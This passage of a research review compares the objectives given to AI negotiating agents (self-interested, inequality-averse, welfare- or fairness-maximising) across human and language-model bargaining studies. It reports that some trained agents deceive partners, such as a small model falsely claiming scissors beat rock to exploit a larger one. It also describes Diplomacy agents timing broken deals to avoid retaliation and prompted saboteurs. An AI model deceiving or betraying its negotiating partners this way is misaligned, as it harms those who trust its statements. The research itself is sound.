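|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 2 | **8** | 3.5 | 10 | 2 |
| 5, 5 | 5 | **5** | 10 | 5 |
| 2, 8 | 2 | −2.5 | 10 | 2 |
| 7, 10 | 7 | 4.75 | **17** | **7** |
| No deal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The inequality-averse agent would rather have no deal than get 2 while its partner gets 8. A self-interested agent would take the 2.

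The payoffs of 7 and 10 come from a conversation between a self-interested agent and a person. They could reach a combined 17 because they valued different items. Both did better than they would have with 5 each, but the inequality-averse reward is slightly higher for the even split. Welfare-maximising and fairness-maximising (maximin) agents would both prefer 7 and 10, so results for "fair" agents trained on the inequality-averse reward do not necessarily carry over to maximin agents.

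### How training partners change a self-interested agent

Chawla and colleagues' agents negotiated in English over books, hats and balls. Each side could earn up to 10 points, and both got nothing if they failed to agree. Researchers usually train such an agent by first building a model that imitates conversations between people. A second copy of the model then negotiates with the first and learns from its own score.

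About 80% of the human conversations ended in agreement, so the imitator learned to agree to almost anything. In one example, it accepted a deal that gave it 0 points and its partner 8. An agent trained against the imitator learns to keep demanding more, but not that real people may walk away.

The researchers therefore varied the training partner as well as the reward. They first trained a self-interested agent and an inequality-averse agent against the imitator. They then trained four more agents, two with each reward, each against one of the first two. If a practice conversation reached 20 messages without a deal, both sides got zero. Each of the six agents then negotiated with 90 to 103 people.

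| Agent's reward | Training partner | People's points | Agent's points | Combined points | Ended without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality-averse | Imitator | 5.72 | 5.99 | 11.71 | 5.2% |
| Inequality-averse | Inequality-averse | 5.87 | **6.04** | 11.91 | 6.0% |
| Inequality-averse | Self-interested | 5.59 | 5.80 | 11.39 | 5.2% |
| Self-interested | Imitator | 4.70 | 5.58 | 10.28 | 19.8% |
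| Self-interested | Inequality-averse | 4.59 | 5.20 | 9.79 | 24.4% |
| Self-interested | Self-interested | **6.18** | 5.90 | **12.09** | 9.7% |

The last agent had the same reward as the two above it, but it had practised against a partner that refused to compromise. If both sides held out, there was no deal and no reward, so the agent learned to give way. It also became better at finding deals that suited both sides. Even when failed negotiations are excluded, people earned more with it than with the other self-interested agents.

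People earned an average of 5.73 points with the inequality-averse agents and 5.16 with the self-interested ones, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.03). Combined points were also significantly higher with the inequality-averse agents, at 11.67 against 10.72. The effect of the reward depended on the training partner, and among the self-interested agents the training partner significantly affected how many negotiations failed. The agents' own points did not differ significantly. The self-interested agent with the highest combined score was 0.18 points ahead of the best inequality-averse agent, far too little to establish that it was better, since each score had a standard error of more than 0.4.

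In conversations that ended in a deal, self-interested agents benefited from bargaining hard. They earned 6.79 points, significantly more than the 6.28 earned by inequality-averse agents, but failed negotiations cancelled out this advantage. People were more satisfied with the inequality-averse agents and liked them more, although the self-interested agent that had learned to compromise came close.

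The study provides less evidence about how the worst-off party fared. An average of about 6 points on each side could come from even deals or from lopsided ones that favoured the agent in some conversations and the person in others. Also, in nearly 30% of cases, the two sides entered different final deals, which the researchers had to reconcile by hand.

Piche and colleagues found that training partners had an even stronger effect on language models. They trained a small model on its own payoff against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model set to reason only briefly. The small model learned to exploit it, sometimes by falsely claiming that scissors beat rock and that it therefore valued the coins more. When trained on the same reward with a fixed partner that reciprocated, the small model learned to cooperate, because acting greedily no longer earned it a higher payoff.

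Practice against another negotiator can also matter when the reward is shared. In *Learning to Negotiate*, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026) trained a language model by having it argue over moral and practical dilemmas with a frozen copy of itself. The two copies had opposing priorities, such as cutting costs and raising quality. Another model scored the solution on whether it expanded people's ability to understand, act and support one another, and failure to agree scored zero. This training made the model much better at resolving conflicts. Training for the same kind of score without negotiation could make a model worse at this, because its answers became abstract and did not settle the dispute. The score is a judgement of quality rather than a sum or minimum of the parties' payoffs, so the result doesn't favour either the welfare-maximising or the fairness-maximising objective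 over the other.

### What newer language models learn from self-interested rewards

Much of the 2026 work on training language models to bargain rewards a model for its own result. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model in two-party bargaining, with its economic gains as the reward. The trained model captured more than twice the surplus of much larger models, including GPT-5.4, and kept its advantage against stronger and more hostile partners than it had faced in training. Training on a narrow objective can therefore matter more than general ability.

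An agent's own payoff can be a misleading reward if some negotiations are easier than others. Seven points might be an excellent result when both sides want the same items but a poor one when they want different items. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) therefore compares the agent's result with a reference agreement for the same scenario. The agent is still self-interested, but its reward better reflects what it could reasonably have obtained.

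*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) points out two other difficulties. A model can follow the format of a negotiation perfectly and still accept a bad deal, so the reward has to cover both format and deal quality. If the opponent is also learning, the model has to keep adjusting to its changing behaviour. Chawla and colleagues had this second problem when they tried to train an agent without keeping its partner fixed, which made training unstable.

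### Choosing one partner out of six

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. They move at the same time, and one player's armies can support another's attack, so two players that coordinate can both gain. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) started with agents that had learned to play without communicating and added a procedure for making two-party deals about the next move. The agents had learned to play and to estimate each player's chance of winning through reinforcement learning, but the researchers wrote the negotiating rules themselves.

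In the more detailed version, an agent can propose one deal to each of the other six players. It can then choose one deal from those it has made or received, and the deal takes effect only if the other party chooses it too. An agent that asks for too much is likely to lose its partner to another player.

To decide what to offer, the agent looks for the deal with the highest Nash product for the two parties. In an invented example, agents 1 and 2 each have a 10% chance of winning if they make no deal, and they could make one of three possible deals.

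| Deal | Chances of winning (agent 1, agent 2) | Product of gains | Product if agent 2 could get 13% elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 20%, 11% | 10 × 1 = 10 | Worse for agent 2 than its alternative |
| Y | 15%, 14% | 5 × 4 = **20** | 5 × 1 = 5 |
| Z | 12%, 17% | 2 × 7 = 14 | 2 × 4 = **8** |

Agent 1 would do best with X, but agent 2 would have little reason to choose it over another player's offer, so agent 1 proposes Y. If agent 2 could get 13% by dealing with a third player, Y would be barely worth accepting, and agent 1 would propose Z instead. A player with good alternatives therefore receives better offers.

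Those alternatives depend on what deals the other pairs might agree to. The agent first estimates how each player would do with no deals, then works out the best-scoring deal for each pair. It uses those deals to update what each player could get elsewhere, and repeats the calculation several times.

The agent finds the deal with the highest Nash product for each potential partner, then chooses the one that benefits itself most. If its deal with agent 2 would add 2 points to its chance of winning and its deal with agent 3 would add 3, it chooses agent 3, even if the deal with agent 2 has the larger product. Its objective is self-interested throughout, and it uses the Nash product to find offers that others will accept.

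The agents that could negotiate in this way won up to 2.49 times as often as those that couldn't. In a simpler version, where pairs could agree only not to attack each other, the advantage was up to 56%. These results show the value of making deals, but not whether the Nash product selects better offers than another rule would.

Diplomacy is also a poor test of welfare maximisation. The seven players' chances of winning add up to 100%, so an agent maximising the total would have no reason to prefer one outcome to another. Any combined gain for two partners lowers the combined chances of the other five players, whom the Nash product leaves out.

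A seller with several possible buyers faces a similar choice of partner, but may not know what each buyer would pay. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to sell one product to one of several buyers through separate private conversations, with too few messages to bargain fully with everyone. Leading general-purpose models tended to fixate on the highest early bid. The trained seller learned to question other buyers and start from a high price, and it more often closed a deal with a buyer willing to pay a lot.

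Suppose the product costs the seller £50. One buyer opens at £70 and would go up to £75, while another opens at £60 but would pay £100. A seller that pursues the first buyer can gain at most £25 and misses the chance to gain up to £50 from the second. A welfare-maximising seller should also look for the second buyer, because that sale creates £50 of surplus rather than £25. The price would not affect its reward, whereas a self-interested seller would try to get as close to £100 as possible.

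### When agents can break their agreements

In the Diplomacy experiments above, deals were binding, but the rules of the game allow players to break them. Kramár and colleagues built agents that made deals as before, then chose the move that looked best assuming their partners would keep their word, even if it broke the deal. These agents won two to three times as often as agents that always kept their deals.

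Some agents refused all further deals with any player that had broken one. This greatly reduced the advantage of breaking deals and sometimes reversed it. A stronger defence was to punish the deal-breaker for the rest of the game. The punishing agent changed its objective from its own chance of winning to that chance minus the deal-breaker's. When most players punished in this way, deal-breakers won less often than the agents they had betrayed.

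The researchers then tuned an agent, playing against six punishing agents, to choose the best moment to break a deal. It learned to wait until it had a lot to gain and its partners were too weak to retaliate effectively. It kept at least 99.7% of its agreements and won only 1% to 1.7% more often than the others. A self-interested agent can therefore be almost completely reliable if its partners will punish it for breaking agreements.

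Punishing another player puts an agent at a disadvantage, however, because it is no longer concentrating on winning. The disadvantage grows when many players break their deals, which gives self-interested agents a reason to stop punishing. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of punishing agents was nearly but not completely stable.

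## When agents with different objectives meet

A welfare-maximising agent and a fairness-maximising agent may both prefer any deal to none but fail to reach one, because each holds out for a different deal. Stastny and colleagues call this *normative disagreement* and illustrate it with a small game. Two players choose B or S at the same time. If both choose B, player 1 gets 4 and player 2 gets 1. If both choose S, each gets 2. If their choices differ, neither gets anything.

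| Outcome | Payoffs | Total | Minimum | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose B | (4, 1) | **5** | 1 | 4 |
| Both choose S | (2, 2) | 4 | **2** | 4 |
| A shared coin toss decides | (3, 1.5) on average | 4.5 | 1.5 | **4.5** |
| Different choices | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A fair coin toss is the lottery with the highest Nash product. If both players choose B with probability *p* and otherwise both choose S, their average payoffs are 2 + 2p and 2 − p. The product is 4 + 2p − 2p², which is highest when *p* is one half. Both players must see the same toss, because if each tossed its own coin, their choices would differ half the time.

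If player 1's agent maximises the total payoff and player 2's maximises the minimum payoff, the first chooses B, the second chooses S, and both players get nothing. Neither agent is self-interested, and either could do better on its own objective by switching. The total would rise from 0 to 4 if the first agent switched to S, and the minimum would rise from 0 to 1 if the second switched to B.

The disagreement arises only when the payoffs are asymmetric. If the two agreements paid (3, 2) and (2, 3), choosing between them by a shared coin toss would give each player 2.5 on average, and agents using any standard that treats the players alike would accept it.

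Whether a fairness-maximising agent accepts an offer also depends on timing. In the turn-taking game of Benac and colleagues, it would accept (4, 1) on the last turn, because refusing would give a minimum payoff of zero. On an earlier turn, it might refuse and wait for its chance to propose (2, 2).

### Training agents to cooperate and punish

Stastny and colleagues adapted a 2017 training method by Adam Lerer and Alexander Peysakhovich. Each agent learns a cooperative strategy and a punishing one. The two players' cooperative strategies together maximise a chosen *welfare function*, a formula that scores outcomes for the group. The punishing strategy minimises the other player's reward. An agent starts by cooperating, checks the other player's moves against the cooperative strategy, and punishes for a while if it detects defection.

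One welfare function was the total. The other was inequality-averse rather than strict maximin:

welfare = x₁ + x₂ − β × (the average gap between the players' running rewards)

In a single round of the B-or-S game, this gives 5 − 3β for B and 4 for S, so it favours S whenever β is above 1/3. Maximin also favours S, but the two can disagree in other games.

The researchers also used LOLA, a method in which each agent maximises its own reward while accounting for how its behaviour affects what the other agent learns. LOLA agents have no explicit welfare function.

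| Environment | How it works | Competing cooperative outcomes? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma | Both players gain by cooperating, but each is tempted to defect | No |
| Coin Game | Any coin gives its collector 1, but a player loses 2 when the other takes a coin of its colour | No |
| Repeated B-or-S game | Players gain only if they make the same choice | Yes |
| Bargaining Coin Game | Players can collect some coins only together, which benefits one of them more, and can collect others alone | Yes |

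To compare the games, the researchers scored each outcome under each welfare function, from 0 for failed cooperation to 1 for the best possible result, and kept the higher score. A low score therefore meant that the agents had done badly under both functions.

### What happened when separately trained agents met

The researchers tested agents in *self-play*, where each agent played with its training partner, and in *cross-play*, where it played with an agent trained separately. In the prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, agents usually cooperated even in cross-play. In the two games with competing cooperative outcomes, agents scored slightly lower in cross-play than in self-play when they shared a welfare function, and much lower when they did not.

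LOLA agents also failed in the B-or-S game. Some training runs settled on B and others on S, so agents from different runs could clash even though nobody had given them different standards.

These are the cross-play scores for the Bargaining Coin Game. The last row and column cover agents that can use either welfare function.

| First player's agent | Second player: total | Second player: inequality-averse | Second player: either |
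|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 0.82 | **0.12** | 0.69 |
| Inequality-averse | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

When the agents had different welfare functions, they scored 0.12 or 0.92, depending on which player had which function. A likely explanation is that an inequality-averse agent takes extra coins if its player gains less from the shared ones, and a welfare-maximising partner mistakes this for defection. If the player who gains less has the welfare-maximising agent, that agent takes no extra coins, so its partner has nothing to punish. Stastny and colleagues did see agents punish moves that served another reasonable welfare function. In the B-or-S game, the agents didn't punish each other, but they also had no way to respond to the disagreement.

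### Agents that can change their standard

The proposed remedy is to give an agent several welfare functions. If its partner seems to be following a different function, the agent picks again at random from its own set. It punishes only what it judges to be real defection. In the table, making the second agent flexible raises the worst pairing's score from 0.12 to 0.69, and making the first flexible raises it to 0.91.

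In the B-or-S game, this failed only when the two agents' sets shared no welfare function. Finding a shared function could still take time. If two agents have ten functions each but share only one, and both choose again at random whenever they clash, the chance that both pick the shared function is 1 in 100 each time. Stastny and colleagues suggest giving more weight to functions that the partner is likely to use.

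Agents might also reach agreement gradually. *Bargaining via Weber's law* (2024) describes a result by van Damme in which players who start from different bargaining solutions negotiate in steps and converge on the Nash solution if their attitudes to risk meet certain conditions.

### The cost of being flexible

A flexible agent ends up following the standard of a partner that never changes. The next table shows the payoffs in the B-or-S game once the agents settle on a choice, assuming two flexible agents are equally likely to settle on B or S.

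| Player 1's agent | Player 2's agent always maximises the minimum | Player 2's agent is flexible |
|---|---|---|
| Always maximises the total | (0, 0) | (4, 1) |
| Flexible | (2, 2) | (3, 1.5) |

Each player does best with a fixed agent if the other player's agent is flexible, and with a flexible agent if the other's is fixed. The people deploying the agents therefore face a bargaining problem of their own. A self-interested person could also choose whichever respectable standard favoured them, without misreporting any payoffs.

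Stastny and colleagues prove a limit on how well agents can do if they hold different standards and refuse to be exploited. In this game, the limit is 2 for player 1 and 1 for player 2. If player 1's agent could get more than 2 by following its own standard against an opponent that maximises the minimum payoff, player 1 would have a reason to abandon the (2, 2) agreement, which would therefore not be an equilibrium. The same argument limits player 2 to the 1 it gets under the (4, 1) agreement.

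Agents may be able to guarantee themselves those same payoffs. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies self-interested players represented by programs that can read each other's code. If the programs' default choices clash, each program announces a set of outcomes it would accept instead, and a fixed rule selects one from the overlap. Under certain assumptions about what the players believe, each player has good reason to accept enough outcomes to guarantee everyone at least the lowest payoff they would get in any Pareto-optimal outcome. In the B-or-S game, those minimum payoffs are (2, 1), the average from a lottery with equal chances of (4, 1), (2, 2) and (0, 0).

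The result extends to more players, but the guaranteed gain can be zero. This happens when firms can divide a gain freely, as in the delivery example, because a Pareto-optimal deal might leave any one of them with nothing.

### Language models with conflicting instructions

In *Sharing the Road* (Zhou, Chen and Li, 2026), two copies of Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, negotiated over road space. One represented self-driving vehicles and the other human drivers. Each agent had instructions either to be fair to both groups or to get as much space as possible for its own. The agents had five rounds to make claims that added up to no more than the whole road. If they failed, each group received space in proportion to its traffic.

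With traffic-safety information in the prompt, the agents agreed in 32% of negotiations when both were aggressive and 99% when both were fair. When only one was fair, they agreed in 84% of negotiations if the fair agent represented self-driving vehicles and 55% if it represented human drivers. The fair agent for human drivers often argued that they needed more space for safety. Without the safety information, the agreement rate for this pairing rose to 70%. Evidently, agents could interpret "fair" in ways that favoured their own side.

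Two fair agents could also concede too much. Only 73% of their negotiations ended in an agreement that used more than 80% of the road, and in many of the rest they left space that neither side claimed.

In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026) had language models debate how to share scarce hospital resources among eight patients. They gave one agent documents on an ethical framework, such as utilitarianism or John Rawls's concern for the worst-off. Its partner had either no assigned framework or instructions to favour some demographic groups. After three rounds, each agent submitted its own final allocation. The researchers ran 600 debates and measured the share of each patient's needs that received at least some resources.

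The agent given Rawls's framework allocated the worst-off patient an average share of 0.67 after debating the neutral partner and 0.59 after debating the biased one. The biased partner allocated that patient an average of only 0.06. Chaki and colleagues interpret this as the fair agent compromising while its partner did not. But the agents never had to agree on one allocation, so the experiment doesn't show whose standard would have prevailed in a binding deal.

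The documents also did not make the agents reliably maximise the matching quantity. With the neutral partner, an agent given a framework that prioritises disadvantaged people achieved a higher minimum than the Rawlsian agent, 0.74 against 0.67. It also did better than the utilitarian agent on expected survival, the study's utilitarian measure.

### Unanimity among three or more parties

Stastny and colleagues' experiments had only two players, so we mostly have to infer what they imply for larger groups. If everyone must agree, one agent with a fixed standard can refuse any deal that doesn't meet it, however many flexible agents there are. Two agents with different fixed standards can block a deal even if all the others are flexible.

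Agents also have to be more flexible when more than two negotiate. Suppose one agent accepts total welfare or minimum welfare as the standard, a second accepts minimum welfare or the Nash product, and a third accepts the Nash product or total welfare. Any two of them share a standard, but no standard is acceptable to all three. Even when all agents accept the same two standards, if they each pick one at random simultaneously, they all match half the time with two agents, a quarter of the time with three, and one time in sixteen with five.

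Debate might help by producing a compromise. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues, 2026) used language-model agents to repeat a human experiment in which groups of five had to agree unanimously on a principle for distributing income before they knew who would earn what. The options were to maximise the lowest income, maximise the average, or maximise the average with either a guaranteed minimum or a limit on inequality. In the main comparison, 29 of 33 agent groups chose the average with a guaranteed minimum, and three failed to agree. Of 34 human groups, 23 chose the same principle and seven failed to agree.

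This compromise does not specify the minimum. Among the four invented agreements A to D, a minimum of 2 for everyone would select B, a minimum of 4 would select D, and a minimum of 5 would select C. Agents that agreed on the principle could therefore repeat their original dispute when they set the minimum.

The high agreement rate may also reflect similar starting views. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) finds that the majority view after a debate among agents usually matches the answer the underlying model gives on its own. In Deck and colleagues' study, 14 of 33 groups using Chinese models chose to maximise the lowest income, compared with 4 of 33 using US models. Agents failed to agree in 15 of 34 groups prompted in Spanish, compared with 4 of 34 prompted in English. Agents from different developers might therefore agree less often than these results suggest.

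### Majority rule

Under majority rule, a single stubborn agent can no longer block a deal, but the group may have no stable choice. Consider three possible agreements among three parties:

| Agreement | Payoffs | Total | Minimum | Party 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | (3, 3, 13) | **19** | 3 | 3 |
| Y | (2, 8, 8) | 18 | 2 | **8** |
| Z | (4, 5, 6) | 15 | **4** | 5 |

Suppose party 1's agent maximises the total, party 2's maximises its own payoff, and party 3's maximises the minimum. X beats Y by two votes to one, Y beats Z, and Z beats X. If the group votes on two agreements and then votes between the winner and the third, the third always wins. Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore choose the outcome. The same cycle appears if party 2's agent maximises the Nash product instead, so it does not require a self-interested agent.

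*L-MAD* (2026), a study of legal debates among language models, has its agents seek unanimity first and accepts a majority of more than 66% if time runs out. This stops one agent from causing a deadlock. But in a group of three, two votes would be enough, so the same cycle could return. An agent that expected to be in the final majority would also have little reason to compromise earlier.

Punishing disagreement could make matters worse in a group, because it may also harm parties that were cooperating. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports on 11 language models that could pay to punish other agents. Contributions to the group fell most for the models that spent the most on punishment. This is a correlation between models, so it doesn't establish that punishment caused the falls.

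### Freedom to choose another partner

An agent that can find another partner can still reach a deal when standards clash, and having that option limits how far a partner with a fixed standard can exploit it. In the delivery example, suppose firm 3's agent insists on equal thirds while the other two agents are self-interested. Firms 1 and 2 do better as a pair, so firm 3 gets nothing, whereas a more flexible agent could have accepted 0.08.

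Firm 1 could insist on equal thirds more successfully. Firms 2 and 3 can gain only 0.01 without Firm 1, so both do better by agreeing. Insisting on a fixed standard therefore works best for an agent that the others can't easily replace.

The freedom to leave can also keep groups from settling. In *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) let six agents based on 2024 models move between groups. With the best prompting method, 73% of runs ended with no agent preferring to move, compared with 42% when the researchers only asked each agent for its preference. All the agents valued groups by the same rule, so different objectives did not cause the instability. In one run, an agent with inconsistent preferences repeatedly joined and left the same group.

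Over many encounters, a minority that keeps to its own standard might change the standard everyone else uses. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) cites evidence that a committed minority can overturn a shared convention in a population of language-model agents. Agents may be less willing to change a convention that decides who gets what, since giving way could leave the people they represent worse off.

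## Language-model agents told to be selfish, fair or cooperative

Most people who use a language model to negotiate will give it written instructions rather than retrain it, and will rely on it to interpret and follow them throughout the negotiation. A model that concedes readily without being told to will seem cooperative under almost any prompt, so the baseline for judging an instruction is how the model behaves without it.

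### Bargaining without a special objective

*From Chats to Markets* tested five models on 160 buying and selling tasks, from taxi rides to apartment rentals. Each contract set a price and several other terms, such as delivery time or lease length, and neither side knew how the other valued them. The price only moves money between buyer and seller, so the total payoff depends on the other terms. If faster delivery is worth £6 to the buyer and costs the seller £2, including it adds £4 to the total at any price.

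The prompts leaned towards self-interest, describing the buyer as looking for a good deal and the seller as "trying to maximize profit while being reasonable". The models reached agreement easily, with at most 8.2% of any model's negotiations running out of time and an average length of three to seven rounds. Good agreements were rarer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came close to the maximum total most often, but in only about a fifth of its deals. No model reached deals that were both close to the maximum and reasonably balanced more than 8.9% of the time.

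The table shows averages over all tasks. A total of 1 is the most the two sides could have achieved. A task counts as zero if it ended without a deal or with one that left either side worse off than no deal.

| Model | Total | Minimum | Minimum as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | **0.54** | **0.148** | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.43 | 0.126 | 29% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.41 | 0.119 | 29% |
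| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.35 | 0.083 | 24% |
| InternVL3-38B | 0.29 | 0.085 | 29% |

The models with the highest totals also had the highest minimums, and the worse-off side's share of the total varied little. The models therefore seem to differ in skill rather than in how much weight they give to fairness. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* likewise finds that a model's capability determines how much of the possible gain it achieves and how reliably it avoids contracts that leave it worse off.

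Such bad contracts seem to have been common. Gemini's agreed contracts averaged 67% of the maximum total, but its average over all tasks was 54%. Since only 0.6% of its negotiations ran out of time, about a fifth of them probably ended in a contract that one side should have refused.

Adding buyers or sellers lowered Gemini's average total by about 10%, from 0.58 to 0.52, and its minimum by about 19%, from 0.172 to 0.139. These figures cover only the buyer and seller who sign, not anyone left without a deal.

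### Generous offers that do not maximise the total

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* compared 216 people with two 2024 models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, in a three-player trading game. Each player started with ten chips of each colour. Green chips were worth 50 cents to everyone, and each player had a private value between 10 cents and $1 for every other colour. On each of nine turns, one player offered the other two a swap, such as four red chips for three green ones. If both accepted, one was picked at random to make the trade.

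Everyone's stated goal was to increase the value of their own chips. In the version with three colours, groups of GPT-4o agents achieved 62% of the highest total that was possible without leaving anyone worse off, and groups of people achieved 59%. People usually offered about as many chips as they asked for, while the language models often offered more, sometimes five for one. The models also proposed many trades that would have gained them little or cost them money. Other copies of the same model usually accepted these offers.

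These concessions do not necessarily maximise welfare, because a generous trade can lower the players' combined payoff. Suppose a red chip is worth 60 cents to player A and 40 cents to player B, and a green chip is worth 50 cents to each. If A gives B five red chips for one green chip, A loses $2.50 and B gains $1.50, so the combined payoff falls by $1. An agent that gives chips away out of habit is maximising neither welfare nor fairness, since maximising welfare means moving chips to whoever values them most, and maximising fairness also requires knowing who is worst off.

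The researchers also wrote a purely self-interested program for the game. It estimated its opponents' valuations from the trades they had accepted and refused, and proposed the trade with the highest expected gain for itself, given the chance that someone would accept. Other players often refused, because it asked for more chips than it offered. Even so, groups of these programs achieved between 74% and 80% of the highest total, more than people or language models. They accepted only trades that benefited them, so every completed trade helped both sides and raised the total.

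By being generous, the models also gave up chips that they could have used in better trades later. The researchers suggest that models learn to be generous when developers train them to be helpful in conversation, but they did not test this. They also never mixed the three types of player, so the experiment does not show how much a self-interested opponent would have gained from the models' generosity.

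### Six parties told to compromise or be greedy

Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, changed the agents' objectives through their prompts. In their main game, a company that wants to build a coastal sports zone negotiates with a ministry, a city governor, a trade union, neighbouring cities and an environmental group. The parties have to settle five issues: the government grant, the location, environmental protection, compensation for the other cities, and hiring rules. There are 720 possible deals.

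Each party has a secret score for every option and a minimum total score that it needs from a deal. A deal's total for any party is at most 100. For the company, a £2 billion grant is worth 35 points, a £1.5 billion grant 29, and no grant 0. Its minimum is 55. The agents take turns to speak for 24 rounds, then the company's agent proposes a final deal. The deal passes if it meets the minimums of at least five parties, including the company and the ministry. About 55 possible deals pass this test, and 12 meet the minimums of all six parties. If the final deal fails, each party gets its minimum score.

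The researchers check the final deal against the parties' scores instead of having the agents vote on it, so the experiment tests what agents offer and argue for rather than what they accept.

The researchers describe each agent's intended objective with a formula. The agent should choose a deal that meets its own minimum and maximises:

w₁ × (its own score) + w₂ × (its estimate of the second party's score) + … + w₆ × (its estimate of the sixth party's score)

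An agent that weighted all parties' scores equally would be welfare-maximising, subject to a minimum payoff for itself. "Compromising" agents give their own score no more weight than any other party's, while "greedy" agents give it much more. A saboteur also puts a negative weight on a victim's score and does best if the talks fail.

The models were not given these weights. The prompts instructed compromising agents to aim for a balanced deal and accommodate the other parties. "Balanced" could mean a high total, a high minimum or small gaps, so the compromising condition does not cleanly represent either a welfare or a fairness objective. No agent was told to maximise the lowest score.

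These are the results for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time.

| Instructions | Final deal passed | Final deal satisfied all six |
|---|---|---|
| All compromising | **81%** | **33%** |
| Environmental group greedy | 57% | 30% |
| Company greedy | 27% | 9% |
| Two of the project's beneficiaries greedy | 65% | 15% |
| One saboteur, free to choose a victim | 63% | – |
| One saboteur, assigned a victim | 58% | – |

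The researchers ran each version 20 times, so only the drop to 27% is clearly larger than chance variation. The saboteur results aren't directly comparable with the others, because deals in those runs had to satisfy all five remaining parties.

A greedy agent could do well when the others made concessions. In one negotiation, the parties converged on the deal that scored highest for the greedy agent. In another, the company's agent accepted the strictest environmental option, which was worth nothing to it, and proposed a final deal worth 49 points, 6 below its minimum. It was trying to get a bonus that applied only if everyone agreed. When two beneficiaries were greedy, the ministry's score tended to fall slightly. Since the ministry can veto any deal, demanding too much of it can leave everyone with only their minimum.

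Greed is riskier for the company than for the environmental group, because the company writes the final proposal. A party's expected gain over its minimum is the chance of success multiplied by its average gain when the deal passes. When the company was greedy, the success rate fell from 81% to 27%, so it would need to gain three times as much from each successful deal to break even. When the environmental group was greedy, the rate fell only to 57%, so it would need to gain about 1.4 times as much. An instruction to be self-interested can therefore help one party and hurt another, depending on how much the deal relies on that party to find common ground.

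### How much of the result came from the instruction

GPT-4's offers changed with its instructions. Playing the same party, it proposed the deals worth least to itself when told to compromise. When told to be greedy, it asked for more but still left the other parties with fairly high scores. When told to sabotage the talks, it proposed deals that were good for itself and bad for the group. The prompts never specified which deals to propose, so GPT-4 had to infer what each instruction meant for its offers. GPT-3.5, an earlier and weaker model, failed to do this when given the sabotage instruction.

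Other parts of the prompt mattered at least as much. When every agent was told to compromise, GPT-4's success rate ranged from 15% to 81% depending on which reasoning steps the prompt asked for. Agents did best when told to infer what the others wanted, choose a deal and plan their next move. Asking them to also recalculate their scores for earlier proposals and list several candidate deals lowered success, because they then tended to choose the deals that scored highest for themselves, even though they were still told to compromise.

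GPT-4 agents told to compromise satisfied everyone less often as the number of parties grew, from 90% of negotiations with three parties to 81% with four, 66% with five and 33% with six. Results from two-party experiments may therefore overstate how well an instruction to compromise works in larger groups.

García, Hájková and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, repeated the work with GPT-4o mini and a range of open-weight models. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters struggled to follow the format or respond coherently, while the larger ones approached the performance of commercial models. The researchers also added a measure of inequality and a baseline without communication, to test whether agents can succeed without interacting. Both studies predate the models of 2026, so their success rates are a poor guide to current agents'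 performance.

### Greedy, fair and selfless bargainers

In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) tested how agents make and respond to offers in a version of the ultimatum game. A proposer suggests how to split $10, and a responder accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, the proposer can make another offer, for up to five rounds. If they still have no deal, both get nothing. The researchers prompted each agent to be greedy, fair or selfless. Each of the nine pairings of proposer and responder types played about 300 games across six models and several ways of prompting them to reason.

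Two fair agents reached a deal in every game, almost always in the first round. A greedy proposer and a selfless responder agreed in 95% of games, and two greedy agents in 93.7%. These rates are the share of games that reached a deal within five rounds, not the share of individual offers that responders accepted.

The figure for two greedy agents is surprisingly high. Based on experiments with people, Yadav and colleagues expected a greedy proposer to open by asking for at least 70% and a greedy responder to hold out for at least 60%. They can't both get what they want, so at least one had to give way in nearly every game.

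A self-interested agent may still accept a low offer. In the last round, a responder that refuses $1 gets nothing, so an agent maximising its own payoff should take the dollar. An agent that insists on $6 is following a different rule, which may earn it less. Against a responder that maximises its payoff, a self-interested proposer would ask for nearly everything in the last round. The greedy proposers settled for 60% to 64% on average, so they didn't fully exploit their position either.

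"Selfless" does not match any of the three objectives. Every agreement totals $10, so a welfare-maximising responder would accept any split. A fairness-maximising responder would prefer $5 each, but in the last round it would accept any split that gave both sides something. The selfless responders were supposed to keep no more than $4 and turn down offers that were too generous to them. If two agents each insist that the other take more, they risk reaching no agreement and losing the whole $10.

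The study also recorded the strategy each agent chose before acting. A revision in October 2026 corrected the original analysis of these strategies, which had included combinations that never occurred. Greedy proposers chose a greedy opening strategy in 896 of 899 games, fair ones chose a fair strategy in 848 of 900, and selfless ones chose a generous strategy in 740 of 899.

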